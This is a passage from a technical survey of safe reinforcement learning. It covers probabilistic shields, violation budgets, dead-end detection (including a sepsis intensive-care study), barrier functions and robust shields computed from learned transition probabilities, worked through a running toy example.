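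The relative threshold blocks the shortcut only because the detour on foot is perfectly safe. If walking failed once in a thousand times, a shield with δ = 0.04 would allow the shortcut on every visit to s1. Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a sequence of bad choices can make a violation very likely. They mention a stricter alternative that calculates each risk as if the agent chose the worst action at every later step. In the example, a 5% limit on this worst-case risk would keep the detour, walking and the jump, but not the shortcut. In general, such a shield may leave some states with no allowed action, or restrict the agent too much.

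Permissive strategies avoid the problem too, because v(s1) covers every way the agent can combine the allowed actions. But a permissive strategy allows the same actions on every visit, so it cannot permit the shortcut once or twice and then forbid it, even though a 5% threshold would allow that.

### Carrying a violation budget

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, solve this by adding the remaining violation budget to the state. The agent starts with a budget equal to the permitted violation probability. Before each step, it chooses the probability x(a) of taking each action and announces a budget α(s′) for every possible next state. If the current budget is q, these choices must satisfy

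Σ x(a) P(s′ | s, a) α(s′) ≤ q, summed over all actions a and next states s′.

The average budget after the step therefore cannot exceed the budget before it. In addition, α(s′) must be at least r(s′), the lowest violation probability any policy can achieve from s′ over unlimited time.

With a budget of 0.05 in s1, the agent may take the shortcut to s2, which needs at least 0.02, and keep the full 0.05. If it then goes back, it must set aside 0.2 for the 10% chance of landing in s3. This uses 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 of the budget on average and leaves at most 0.03 / 0.9 ≈ 0.033 for s1. After a second loop, about 0.015 remains, less than the 0.02 that s2 needs, so the agent can no longer take the shortcut every time. It can still take it with a probability of up to about 74%, because 0.74 × 0.02 ≈ 0.015, but this leaves no budget for s4, where it would have to walk. Or it can always take the detour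 and use the remaining budget in s4 by jumping with a probability of about 30%. Either way, its total risk stays within 5%.

The safety proof tracks the budget during a run. In a violation state, r is 1, so the budget must also be 1. The average budget never rises during a run, so the probability of reaching a violation cannot exceed the starting budget. This bound holds both during and after learning.

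Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove that the best policy under the shield obtains as much reward as the best safe policy in the original MDP, provided the values of r are exact. Approximate values must be slightly too high, because values that are too low could let the agent enter a state that is riskier than allowed. The recursion for rₖ starts at zero and approaches r from below, so stopping it early is unsafe. The method instead uses algorithms that also compute an upper bound. As this bound gets closer to r, the agent's reward approaches the optimum, as long as some policy is strictly safer than the threshold requires.

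The budget also allows the randomised policy that pruning could not represent. With a starting budget of 0.1, the agent can assign 0.2 to s2 and 0.05 to s4 and take the shortcut one third of the time, so that the average assigned budget is exactly 0.1.

This doesn't contradict the proof by Heck and colleagues that no shield can allow every safe policy and block every unsafe one, because their proof covers shields that receive only the history and the agent's current choice. With a budget shield, the agent also specifies in advance which next states it intends to take risks in. In their five-state MDP, the agent can assign a budget of 1 to one of the two equally likely states and 0 to the other, so it may take the fatal action only in the first.

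For agents that make no such announcement, Heck and colleagues propose shields that rely on assumptions about what happens in the branches the agent didn't reach. Their optimistic shield assumes the safest behaviour in those branches. It blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions in their experiments, but its safety guarantee is weak. The pessimistic shield assumes the worst behaviour and is safe, but in the experiments it allowed no more actions than a classical shield. They also build safe shields step by step from records of past choices. These shields allow considerably more actions, but may need a very large number of records.

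*RECREG* (2026) uses a simpler budget, with a separate limit on the added risk at each step. If these limits add up to at most ε and a safe backup policy is available from the start, the whole run stays safe with probability at least 1 − ε. But if the designer fixes the limits in advance, the agent can't carry unused risk over to later steps. *ProSh* (2025) tracks a budget of expected discounted cost instead of violation probability and works with model-free learning. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* builds directly on the shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, replacing the known transition probabilities with ranges estimated from data.

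### Whether shielded agents learn faster

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the budget shield in six environments with permitted violation probabilities between 0.1% and 5%, using PPO, a standard learning algorithm. The shielded agent stayed within the limit throughout training. It usually learned slightly more slowly than PPO without a shield, and much more slowly in two grid worlds where the direct route to the goal runs close to lava, because it had to find a longer route while the unshielded agent learned to go straight ahead. Two common methods that learn to respect a safety limit without a shield also kept violations down, but earned much less reward.

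This seems to conflict with the faster learning that Alshiekh and colleagues saw in the water tank and the car. The difference probably depends on whether dangerous actions can earn high reward. If an unsafe action ends the episode with a penalty, a shield keeps the agent from wasting tries on it. *Safety Through Permissibility* (Politowicz, Mazumder and Liu, 2024) explicitly assumes that every unsafe action earns the lowest possible reward and ends the episode, so it can never belong to the best policy. Its shield blocks unsafe actions and others that cannot be optimal, and agents using it learned faster in three test problems. The method applies only to deterministic environments, and users must specify which actions to block. The assumption fails in the running example because the policy with the highest average reward takes the shortcut.

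Part of the reported learning speed also comes from how researchers measure it. During training, a shielded agent earns more reward as soon as the shield prevents accidents, even if the agent itself has learned nothing. In the first Snake experiment by Könighofer and colleagues, the shielded agent won 96 of 100 games and the unshielded one won 54, but the shield stayed on throughout the shielded agent's games. Measuring what the agents had learned would have required testing both without the shield.

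### What happens when the shield is removed

Könighofer and colleagues ran this test with a second group of agents, which used neural networks. One agent trained without a shield, and another trained with a shield that limited the risk of each action to 1%. Two more trained with shields that had limits of 1% and 50% and also penalized the agent 100 points for each blocked action. After training, each agent played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with the 1% shield.

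| Training | Games won without a shield | Games won with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield, 1% limit | 698 | 906 |
| Shield with penalties, 1% limit | 776 | 919 |
| Shield with penalties, 50% limit | 741 | 925 |

When the agents ran without a shield, the one trained without a shield did best by a wide margin. It had learned from collisions to avoid them, while the others had relied on the shield. The penalties helped only partly. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the penalties may come too early to be a clear signal, because the shield blocks an action several steps before the collision it might cause. The Pong agent described earlier had a similar problem when its human overseer stopped blocking catastrophic actions.

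With the shield on, the four agents performed almost equally well. The largest difference was 19 games in 1,000, and chance could easily produce a difference of 10 or 15. So safe training gave these agents no lasting disadvantage as long as the shield stayed in place. A designer who plans to remove the shield would do better to train the agent without one in a simulator, where collisions do no harm. Even the agent trained without a shield won 43 more games when one was added afterwards.

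## Learning unsafe actions from observed violations (2019 to 2024)

An agent that has no safety model, no initial safe set and no mentor can learn what is dangerous only by causing violations. R-max with deletion limits these to one per directly unsafe state-action pair, provided the agent can stop in dead-end states. Researchers have since studied two other ways to learn from violations. In one, the agent estimates how likely each pair is to lead to a violation and chooses risky pairs less often. In the other, it records only whether a pair can lead to a violation, and never chooses such a pair again.

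### A separate value for bad endings

In *Dead-ends and Secure Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Sharma and colleagues (2019) wanted to stop agents from wasting training time. In some games, a character that steps off a bridge keeps falling for a while before the game ends, and nothing the player does during the fall can change the outcome. Fatemi and colleagues call the states during such a fall dead-ends. The term covers only lost states, from which failure is certain, so it excludes s3 in the running example, where going left succeeds 80% of the time.

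If many states are lost and the reward is far away, an agent that explores at random almost never reaches the reward. Fatemi and colleagues call this the bridge effect. Their remedy is a second value function, which the agent learns alongside the ordinary one. Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri (2020), in *Secure Exploration For Reinforcement Learning*, a patent application by two of the paper's authors, describe the algorithm. For this second function, the agent receives −1 when it reaches a bad ending and 0 otherwise. After taking action a in state s and arriving in s′, it updates its estimate:

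q(s, a) ← (1 − α) q(s, a) + α (r + max q(s′, a′)),

where r is the separate reward, α is the learning rate, and the maximum is over the actions available in s′ (or zero if the episode has ended). With enough data, −q(s, a) approaches the lowest probability of a bad ending that any policy can achieve after this action. The shield of Jansen and colleagues calculates the same kind of risk from a given model, but this agent learns it from experience.

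The update doesn't discount later steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, a failure 100 steps after the fatal mistake would count as only about −0.37, so a mistake that led to failure slowly would look safer than one that led to it quickly.

The agent then caps the probability π(s, a) with which it chooses each action:

π(s, a) ≤ 1 + q(s, a).

If an action leads to failure at least 80% of the time, the agent may choose it at most 20% of the time. In the simplest version, the secure random walk, the agent chooses each action with probability proportional to 1 + q(s, a). All estimates start at zero, so every action is equally likely at first.

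Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri tested this on a game in which every step off a narrow bridge is eventually fatal. They report that standard exploration methods may need millions of episodes to learn to cross. An agent using the secure random walk learned to cross a 25-step bridge in fewer than 3,000 episodes. On an 11-step bridge, the agent learned fastest when it always explored this way instead of sometimes switching to the action with the highest estimated reward.

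The cap works well on the bridge because the bad actions there always fail. It does little in the running example, where the secure random walk ends up choosing the jump in s4 49% of the time instead of 50%. The agent therefore keeps falling in about one visit out of 41, however much it has learned. In some states the agent cannot satisfy the cap. If both available actions fail 70% of the time, it may choose each with a probability of at most 0.3, but the two probabilities must add up to 1.

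### Treatments to avoid in intensive care

Doctors cannot let an algorithm experiment on patients, but hospital records contain many bad outcomes it can learn from. In *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021) used such records to look for treatments to avoid. They argue that the data are too limited to identify the best treatment but may be enough to recognise a dangerous one.

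Their data came from 19,611 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, of whom 1,881 died. The records contained 44 measurements, which the researchers averaged over four-hour periods. They defined 25 treatments by combining five levels of intravenous fluid with five levels of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure.

They trained three neural networks. The first condensed each patient's history into a state. The second, the D-network, used the −1 reward for bad endings to estimate the lowest achievable probability of death after each treatment. The third, the R-network, used a +1 reward for recovery to estimate the highest achievable probability of survival. If every stay ends in death or recovery, the two exact probabilities add up to 1, so the R-network is only used to check the D-network for errors.

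A treatment received a red flag if its estimated risk of death was at least 25% or its estimated chance of recovery, from the R-network, was at most 75%. The thresholds for a yellow flag were 15% and 85%. To judge a patient's state, Fatemi and colleagues used the median estimate across all 25 treatments, because the highest estimate could easily be an error.

They tested the networks on 282 patients who died and 2,660 who survived, none of whom were in the training data. Twenty-four hours before death, more than 12% of the treatments given to patients who died had red flags, with a false positive rate of 0.6%. Forty-eight hours before death, the method classified 2.7% of the patients who died as already beyond rescue, with a false positive rate of 0.2%.

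Because far more patients survived than died, even this low rate matters. If both percentages apply to the whole test group, then of the patients the method declared beyond rescue, about eight died and about five survived. A lasting flag was much more informative. A red flag persisted for more than eight hours in 32.6% of the patients who died (about 92 people) and 0.5% of the survivors (about 13).

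Fatemi and colleagues also compared 77 survivors and 74 patients who died, aligning their records at the first flag. The two groups' estimates were similar before the flag and diverged afterwards. The estimates began to drop 4 to 8 hours before the flag, and the treatments given scored worse than the best five of the 25 possible treatments. The researchers conclude that better treatments were available and that some of these deaths may have been preventable.

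The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The same networks scored both the treatments given and the alternatives, and nobody tested the alternatives on patients. Doctors also give more drugs to patients who are getting worse, so a treatment can look harmful because sicker patients receive it. For patients who died, the study counted the last record as death, even if the patient had asked to stop treatment. In such cases, the networks may have learned to predict the decision to stop treatment rather than the point at which the patient could no longer be saved.

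Fatemi and colleagues had not yet tested the method at another hospital or asked clinicians to review its advice, and they warned against using it alone to withhold treatment. *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) replaces the single estimates with distributions of outcomes. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (2023) adds a recovery policy for agents that can still explore.

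### Dropping an action at the first damage

A cap on probabilities lets the agent repeat a risky action indefinitely. Castellano and colleagues instead aim to limit its exposure to unsafe pairs. They begin with a multi-armed bandit, a single-state problem in which the agent repeatedly chooses among actions called arms. If no damage is acceptable, the agent permanently drops an arm the first time it causes damage, as in R-max with deletion, so it never drops a safe arm.

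If arm a causes damage with probability μₐ, the agent pulls it 1/μₐ times on average before dropping it. The expected exposure is therefore at most

Σ 1/μₐ, summed over all unsafe arms.

If left, right and jump in the running example were three arms, the expected exposure would be 5 + 2 + 20 = 27 pulls, and the agent would fall exactly three times if it kept going long enough. This exposure stays finite, whereas regret in standard bandit problems grows without limit as the agent keeps learning.

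Exposure is a poor measure of harm, however, because an arm that rarely fails adds far more exposure than one that always fails, even though each causes only one violation.

### A barrier with two values

In an MDP, damage may come several steps after the mistake. Castellano and colleagues handle this with a barrier function. Let D be 1 at a step that causes damage and 0 at any other step. The barrier value of a state-action pair is

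B(s, a) = the highest expected value of Σ log(1 − D) that any policy can achieve after taking a in s.

A harmless step adds log 1 = 0, and a damaging one adds log 0 = −∞, so any chance of damage makes the expected value −∞. The barrier is therefore 0 for every safe pair and −∞ for every pair that is directly or indirectly unsafe.

They show that the agent can learn the barrier separately from reward. Suppose Q is the expected reward of a policy plus the same logarithmic terms, and B is the barrier value for that policy. Then

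Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + B(s, a).

This works because B is zero if the policy is safe, and Q is already −∞ if it isn't. The agent can learn the barrier from damage alone and use ordinary Q-learning to choose among the remaining state-action pairs. The designer doesn't have to choose a penalty for damage.

In *Assured RL*, an earlier version of this work, Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada (2020) prove that a policy's barrier value is zero exactly when its probability of a violation is zero. A single violation can show that this probability is positive, which is all the barrier records. The second value function of Fatemi and colleagues needs many tries because it estimates how large the probability is.

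All barrier values start at zero. After each step, the agent makes the update

B(s, a) ← B(s, a) + log(1 − d) + max B(s′, a′),

where d is 1 if the step caused damage and the maximum is over the actions in the next state. The agent marks a pair with −∞ if it causes damage or leads to a state where every action already has this mark. The mark is permanent, because adding anything to −∞ leaves it at −∞.

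In the running example, one fall marks "left" in s3 and another marks "right". After that, any state-action pair that takes the agent to s3 is marked too. Once "on" and "back" are marked, the shortcut is marked the next time the agent tries it.

### How long detection takes

The barrier learner repeatedly picks a random pair that has no mark, tries it once and updates the barrier. With |S| states, |A| actions and a known minimum transition probability ρ, Castellano and colleagues bound the expected number of tries T until every unsafe pair has a mark:

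E[T] ≤ (L + 1) × |S||A| / ρ × log(|S||A| + 1).

The lag L measures how far ahead of the damage a dead-end state can lie. It is the highest number given to a dead-end state in the proof for known models. In the example, F has number 0, s3 has number 1 and s2 has number 2, so the lag is 2. The paper's formal definition gives nearly the same layers, but it misses states where one action risks immediate damage and another leads to a dead end. The numbering used here includes those states because it starts with F.

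With four states that offer two actions each and ρ = 0.05, the bound is

3 × 8 / 0.05 × ln 9 ≈ 1,055 tries.

The proof contains a small error. It replaces the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n with log(n + 1), which is always smaller. For example, in a bandit with one safe and one unsafe arm, an agent that picks at random needs 2/μ pulls on average to find the unsafe arm, but the paper's corresponding formula gives only 1.69/μ. Keeping the original sum corrects the error and raises the bound for the example to about 1,305.

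Both figures are far above the true average of about 119 tries. About 66 of these are of unsafe pairs, and exactly three end in a fall. The bound is loose, as Castellano and colleagues acknowledge, because it assumes that every important transition is as rare as the rarest one and that the agent finds the dead-end states one layer at a time.

They also argue that finding unsafe pairs takes far fewer samples than finding a near-optimal policy, which requires about 1/((1 − γ)³ε²) samples per pair, ignoring logarithmic factors. Whether this is true depends on how rare the dangers are. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, a near-optimal policy requires about 1,000 samples per pair, while the barrier requires (L + 1)/ρ = 60 in the example. If a jump failed only once in a million tries, the barrier would require about 3 million.

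### What remembering transitions saves

The barrier stores one mark per pair and doesn't record where each try led. Suppose the agent takes "back" early on, arrives in s3 and finds no marks there. Later, it marks both left and right, which makes s3 a dead-end state. The barrier learner still treats "back" as safe, because it has no record that "back" once led to s3. It must keep trying "back" until it reaches s3 again, which takes ten tries on average.

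An agent that has stored the transition can prune "back" as soon as it deletes the last action in s3. This is faster and safer than waiting until it reaches s3 again. If it cannot stop there, it would have to go left or right, with at least a 20% chance of another fall.

The following averages for the example assume that both agents pick unmarked pairs at random:

| | Barrier update | Stored transitions |
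|---|---|---|
| Tries until all unsafe pairs are found | 119 | 104 |
| Tries of unsafe pairs (exposure) | 66 | 56 |
| Falls | 3 | 3 |
| Upper bound on the average number of tries | 1,305 | 435 |

The upper bound falls to a third because storing transitions removes the factor L + 1. For each unsafe pair, the agent must observe at least one transition that leads to a violation or a dead-end state. The barrier learner has to observe these transitions in order, starting with those next to the violation. An agent that stores transitions can observe them in any order and work out the consequences later with the counter method for known models.

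The saving is small in the example because its chain of dead-end states is short. It is larger in a chain of 20 dead-end states, each with one action that moves the agent one state closer to the violation with probability 0.1 and otherwise returns it to safety. If the agents try every state-action pair once per round, the barrier learner needs about 200 rounds because it waits about ten rounds for each state in turn. The agent with stored transitions needs about 35.

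Neither agent can tell from the marks alone when it has found every unsafe action, but if ρ is known, it can calculate how many tries are enough. For 95% confidence in the example, the barrier learner's formula gives about 5,200 tries after the correction. With stored transitions, 99 tries of each pair are enough, or 792 in total.

The drawback of a transition record is storage. It may need an entry for every possible next state of each state-action pair, while the barrier needs only one mark per pair. The difference is small if each pair has only a few possible next states.

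### A robot and an obstacle

The bound on detection time assumes that the learner can try any state-action pair at any time, as in a simulator that can start in any state. It does not apply to a real robot, which has to travel to a state before it can try an action there. On a long bridge, for example, random exploration can take exponentially many steps to reach the far end.

Castellano and colleagues tested their method on complete episodes in a simulator. A robot moved at 0.5 m/s through a five-by-five-metre square with an obstacle in the middle, choosing a new direction every half second. They divided positions and angles into 3,528 states with eight actions each, which gives 28,224 state-action pairs. The agent first learned the barrier over two million episodes, starting each one in a random state and choosing at random among actions not yet marked unsafe.

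They then gave this barrier to a Q-learning agent that had to reach a target in one corner, and compared it with an ordinary Q-learning agent that received a penalty of 100 for each collision. After 20,000 training episodes, all 100 sampled trajectories of the agent with the barrier reached the target, compared with 49 for the ordinary agent. The numbers were the same after 50,000 episodes. The agent with the barrier also usually took fewer steps, although it stayed further from the obstacle.

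The comparison leaves out the episodes used to learn the barrier, 40 times as many as in the longer training run. For a single task, this experiment does not show that a barrier saves training. The case for a barrier is stronger if a robot has many tasks in the same room, because the barrier doesn't depend on the target and the robot can reuse it for each one.

The wide margin around the obstacle probably comes partly from the division into states. Each position cell is about 24 cm wide, so an action can cause a collision from one side of a cell but not from the other. A single collision marks the action as unsafe for the whole cell.

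### When some damage is acceptable

Dropping an action at the first damage is too strict if a small risk is acceptable. For bandits, Castellano and colleagues also consider a limit μ on the probability of damage per pull. The agent then has to distinguish an arm that is too dangerous from one that has had bad luck. They use a sequential probability ratio test, a method that Abraham Wald published in 1945:

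1. Give each arm a score of zero.
2. After a pull with damage, add ln(μ/(μ − ε)) to the arm's score. After a harmless pull, subtract ln((1 − μ + ε)/(1 − μ)).
3. Drop the arm when its score reaches ln(1/α).

The agent eventually drops every arm whose damage probability is above μ. If an arm's damage probability is μ − ε or less, the agent drops it with probability at most α, however long it continues. The test gives no guarantee for arms whose damage probability is between μ − ε and μ.

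Suppose left, right and jump are arms again, with μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.05. With α = 0.05, each fall adds 0.69 to the score, each success subtracts 0.05, and the agent drops an arm at a score of 3.0. It therefore needs at least five falls to drop any arm. It keeps the jump with a probability of at least 95% and eventually drops left and right. A higher α gets rid of them sooner, as these upper limits on the averages show:

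| | α = 0.05 | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 39 pulls, 8 falls | 15 pulls, 3 falls |
| Right | 12 pulls, 6 falls | 4 pulls, 2 falls |
| Permitted chance of dropping the jump | 5% | 50% |

Reducing exposure therefore discards more safe arms. Widening the margin ε also speeds detection but leaves more arms without a guarantee. Castellano and colleagues found the same trade-off in simulations with 1,000 arms, about half of them unsafe.

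The limits in the table depend on how fast each arm's own score rises. The paper's formula, 1 + ln(1/α)/kl, instead uses kl, the average increase per pull for an arm exactly at the limit μ. It therefore gives the same limit for left and right, about 146 pulls with α = 0.05 and 35 with α = 0.5, which is far higher than necessary for arms this dangerous. With other settings the formula can be too low, because it ignores how far the last damaging pull can push the score past the threshold. As ε approaches μ, the test turns into the rule of dropping an arm at the first damage. This takes 1/μₐ pulls on average, but the formula gives only one. A correct limit, which the table uses, is

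(ln(1/α) + ln(μ/(μ − ε))) / (average increase in the arm's score per pull).

### An allowance for each action

In an MDP, the agent can instead have a fixed allowance of damage for each run. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, avoid copying every state for each possible allowance. They calculate one number k(s, a) for each pair, the smallest allowance with which the agent can safely take it:

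k(s, a) = max [damage(s, a, s′) + min k(s′, a′)].

The maximum is over all possible next states s′, and the minimum is over the actions available in s′. The damage term is 1 if the transition can cause damage and 0 otherwise. The algorithm starts with k(s, a) = 0 for every state-action pair and applies the equation until the values stop changing. The agent may take action a in state s whenever its remaining allowance is at least k(s, a).

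Suppose each fall in the running example uses one unit of the agent's allowance and returns it to s1. The detour and walking then require no allowance, and the other six state-action pairs require one unit each. With an allowance of three, the agent may take any action until its third fall, and only the detour and walking after that. The agent stores eight numbers, one per pair, instead of a safety label for each of the 32 combinations of pair and remaining allowance.

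Like ordinary pruning, this calculation works even if the agent's estimated probabilities are inaccurate, as long as the graph is correct. Here the graph must also record which transitions can cause damage.

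## Shields computed from learned transition probabilities (2021 to 2026)

A shield with a risk limit needs transition probabilities. Jansen et al. and Hamel-De le Court et al. took these from a model that existed before training, while later methods estimate them from the agent's own experience. This is circular at first, because the agent needs a shield to gather data safely, but the shield can't be computed without that data.

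### Taking turns between exploring and building a shield

Tappler, Pranger and colleagues (2022), in *Automata Learning meets Shielding*, start with no model at all. They build on a 2021 method that updates the probabilities on a known transition graph and recomputes the shield at regular intervals, but their agent has to learn the graph too. The method repeats three steps:

1. The agent trains for 1,000 episodes under the current shield, which at first allows everything.
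2. A learning algorithm builds an MDP from all runs recorded so far.
3. A program calculates the risk of each action in this MDP and builds a new shield.

The second step uses the algorithm IOALERGIA, which arranges the runs in a tree, merges branches whose continuations show no statistically significant difference, and turns the counts into frequencies. Before the algorithm runs, the designer reduces each state to the features that matter for safety. In the experiments, which use grids with pits, these features are the type of ground and a list of neighbouring pits. Experience on one tile then applies to every similar tile, much like the analogies in ASE.

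The learned model has no data on actions the agent hasn't tried in a given state. During training, the method treats an untried action as leaving the agent where it is, so the shield allows it. For the final shield, the method treats every untried action as causing a violation. Tappler and colleagues explain that applying this stricter rule from the start would prevent exploration. In the running example, the training rule lets the agent try going left, going right and jumping. The training shield can therefore reduce repeated violations, but it can't prevent the first ones.

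The experiments used 24 grids, eight sizes of each of three layouts, and every test was repeated 30 times. The shield allowed an action if the probability of avoiding a pit for two steps was at least 95% of the best achievable. In the first layout, the direct route crosses slippery tiles next to pits. The shield made almost no difference in the three smallest grids of this layout. In the fourth-smallest, agents with a shield began to reach the goal after about 7,000 episodes, and agents without one needed about twice as many. In the two largest, agents without a shield failed to reach the goal consistently even after 30,000 episodes. In the second layout, where the pits are further from the best paths, the shield made little difference at any size.

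In the largest grid of the first layout, the number of violations still varied widely between runs at the end of training. Tappler and colleagues suspect that some of the learned models missed information relevant to safety. The method would not reveal this, because the shield treats the learned frequencies as exact.

### A belief about each probability

In *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning* (Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2023), the agent tracks how uncertain its estimates of the transition probabilities are. For each state-action pair, it keeps a Dirichlet distribution, which represents its belief about these probabilities with a number for every possible next state. Each observed transition adds 1 to the number for the state reached. The average estimate of a next state's probability is its number divided by the sum of all the numbers. If the agent starts with 1 for landing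 a jump and 1 for falling, the numbers after 59 jumps without a fall are 60 and 1. The average estimate of the risk of falling is then 1/61, or 1.6%, with a standard deviation of about 1.6 percentage points.

The agent approximates the mean and variance of its risk over the next few steps, assuming that it acts as safely as it can after the first action. It allows the action only if

mean + √(variance × C / (1 − C))

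is within the risk limit. By a general result called Cantelli's inequality, the agent can be at least 100 × C% confident that the risk is below this value. For the jump and C = 0.95, the value is 8.7%. The belief itself puts the 95% limit at 4.9%, so the inequality is cautious here, but it has the advantage that it needs only a mean and a variance. If no action passes, the agent takes one with the lowest mean risk.

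The method lowers C towards zero as the agent revisits a state, so that the agent can try actions it is less sure about. In the long run, the method relies on the mean alone. Mitta and colleagues prove that the estimated risk converges to the true risk, but the proof assumes that the agent tries every reachable pair infinitely often, which it won't do if it keeps ruling some out.

In their main experiment, an agent had to cross a narrow bridge in a 20-by-20 grid, where 4% of its moves went in a random wrong direction. It could see which states within two steps were unsafe. These are averages over ten agents:

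| Starting belief and risk limit | Episodes | Crossings | Entries into unsafe states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformed, 33% | 500 | 404.3 | 54.2 |
| Uninformed, 1% | 1,500 | 506.0 | 417.9 |
| Roughly right, 1% | 500 | 384.6 | 0.5 |
| Accurate, 1% | 500 | 407.4 | 14.4 |
| Accurate, 0.33% | 500 | 421.3 | 1.1 |
| Q-learning with a penalty | 1,500 | 414.6 | 990.5 |

For the uninformed agent, the stricter limit led to more violations per episode. Near the water, every action's estimated risk exceeded 1%, so the agent chose at random among actions that looked equally risky. If the chosen action did no harm, its estimated risk fell, and the agent chose it every time from then on. In one run, that action was to stay put next to an unsafe state, and the agent repeated it until it slipped.

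The roughly right belief was safer than the accurate one because its error happened to be on the cautious side, which is a less reassuring reason. The agent overestimated the chance of slipping in a particular wrong direction, at 6.25% instead of the true 1%, so it kept further from the edge.

### How a frequency can approve an unsafe action

The simplest method treats observed frequencies as the true probabilities. Suppose the risk limit in s4 is 2%, the true risk of jumping is 5%, and the agent has jumped 59 times. There is a 5% chance that it has never fallen and a 15% chance that it has fallen once. One fall in 59 is 1.7%, which is within the limit, so about one agent in five would approve the jump. In a model with twenty such actions, the chance of wrongly approving at least one is about 99%. If a wrongly approved action earns more than the safe ones, as the jump does, the agent will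 learn to prefer it.

A confidence interval avoids this. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses Clopper–Pearson intervals, which come from the exact distribution of the counts. If τ is the permitted chance that the interval misses the true probability, the interval after n tries without a fall runs from 0 to

1 − (τ/2)^(1/n).

After 59 tries without a failure, and with τ = 0.05, the upper end of the interval is still 6.1%, so a shield with a 2% limit would block the jump.

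All the intervals must be correct at the same time. In the running example, eight transitions have unknown probabilities, two each for back, left, right and jump. Dividing an error of 5% equally among them raises the upper end of the jump's interval to 9.3%.

Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use a simpler formula, Hoeffding's inequality. It adds and subtracts

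√(ln(2/τ) / (2n))

around the estimated probability. For the same 59 jumps, the upper end is 22%, more than twice as high. Hoeffding's formula doesn't take into account that frequencies close to zero fluctuate less than frequencies near one half. Galesloot and colleagues chose it for its simplicity and note that tighter intervals may be possible.

The difference matters because collecting data on dangerous actions risks failures. With Hoeffding's formula, if 5% of an agent's jumps fail, it needs about 1,150 jumps to bring the upper bound on the failure probability down to 10%. It would fall about 58 times before the shield could allow the jump.

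### The worst case and the best case

An interval MDP gives a lower and an upper bound for each transition probability. Galesloot and colleagues build one from the counts and compute a shield for the worst probabilities within the bounds. If the requirement is to avoid violations, the worst-case risk satisfies

R(s, a) = max Σ P(s′) r(s′),

r(s) = the smallest R(s, a) among the actions available in s.

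The sum is over all next states s′, and the maximum is over all distributions P that respect the bounds. To find the worst distribution, a program can assign each next state its lower bound, then give the remaining probability to the most dangerous next states first, up to their upper bounds. In a violation state, r is 1.

Suppose the agent in the running example has tried each uncertain pair 100 times and the frequencies match the true probabilities. Hoeffding's formula then gives each estimate a margin of error of 17 percentage points either way. The chance that "back" leads to s3 could be as high as 27%, and the chance that "left" fails could be as high as 37%. The worst-case risk of going back is therefore 0.27 × 0.37, or about 10%, while the true risk is 2%. Errors multiply along a route, so the risk of a long route is harder to estimate than the risk of a single step.

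A robust shield uses this worst case. An optimistic shield uses the most favourable probabilities, under which the risk of going back is almost zero. With a risk limit of 5%, the robust shield blocks "back" and the optimistic one allows it.

If the intervals contain the true probabilities, then after any action the robust shield allows, the agent can still continue in a way that keeps the risk within the limit. This guarantee applies to each decision separately and, as Heck and colleagues point out, doesn't bound the risk of a whole run.

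Galesloot and colleagues use the shield for offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of records before it acts. A standard method falls back on the policy that produced the records wherever data are scarce, and assumes that this policy is safe. They drop the assumption and remove blocked actions from that policy as well. In four test problems, each repeated 1,000 times, shielded learners generally did better than unshielded ones with small datasets and about equally well with large ones. In the largest problem, a Pac-Man maze with about 118,000 states, the average return of the worst 1% of shielded runs was higher than the average of all unshielded runs at every dataset size.

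### A game against the worst probabilities

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* combines intervals with the violation budget of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, so the limit covers the whole run. It treats the problem as a game. The agent chooses actions, and an adversary chooses transition probabilities within the intervals and may choose differently after every history. If the current budget is q, the agent takes each action a with a probability x(a) and sets aside a budget α(s′) for each next state, such that

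Σ x(a) × [max Σ P(s′) α(s′)] ≤ q.

The outer sum is over actions, the inner sum over next states, and the maximum over the distributions P that the intervals for that action allow. As before, α(s′) must be at least the lowest risk the agent can guarantee from s′, but now under the worst probabilities the intervals allow.

Suppose the agent is in s4 with a budget of 5%, and the upper end of the interval for the probability of a fall is 9.3%. It may then jump with a probability of up to 0.05/0.093, or 54%, and has to walk the rest of the time. It earns 4.9 on average, compared with 5.7 for always jumping, and its true risk is only 2.7%. As the interval narrows, the agent may jump more often.

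The paper proves that the shield is sound, meaning that every policy it allows keeps the risk within the limit for all probabilities in the intervals. If the intervals cover the true MDP with 95% confidence, the agent is safe with the same confidence, both during and after training. Conversely, the shield allows policies that earn nearly as much as the best safe policy in the true MDP, provided the data are good enough. If a program has computed the worst-case risks exactly, the loss is at most

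2B × ηH / (κ + ηH).

Here B is the largest possible total reward, and η is the largest error in any transition distribution. H is the longest average time until the outcome of a run is settled, and κ is the margin by which the safest policy stays below the risk limit in the worst case.

This bound is very loose. In the running example, B is 10 and κ is 0.05 for a risk limit of 5%. H is at least 21, because an agent that keeps taking the shortcut and going back needs 21 steps on average to finish. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 1 requires an η of about 0.0001, which takes more than 180 million tries of each uncertain pair by Hoeffding's formula. The theorem shows that the loss disappears with enough data, but it is not useful for estimating how much data an experiment needs.

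The method can also work without a known transition graph if the designer supplies a minimum transition probability p. It rules out further next states once the lower bounds on the probabilities of those already seen add up to more than 1 − p. This can take far longer than the direct argument from a clean record. With p = 0.05 and an overall error of 5%, the direct argument needs 99 tries per pair in the running example. The agent needs about 3,000 tries to show from the lower bounds that "left" has no third outcome, because both bounds have to be precise.

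### Tests with 10 to 20,000 samples per pair

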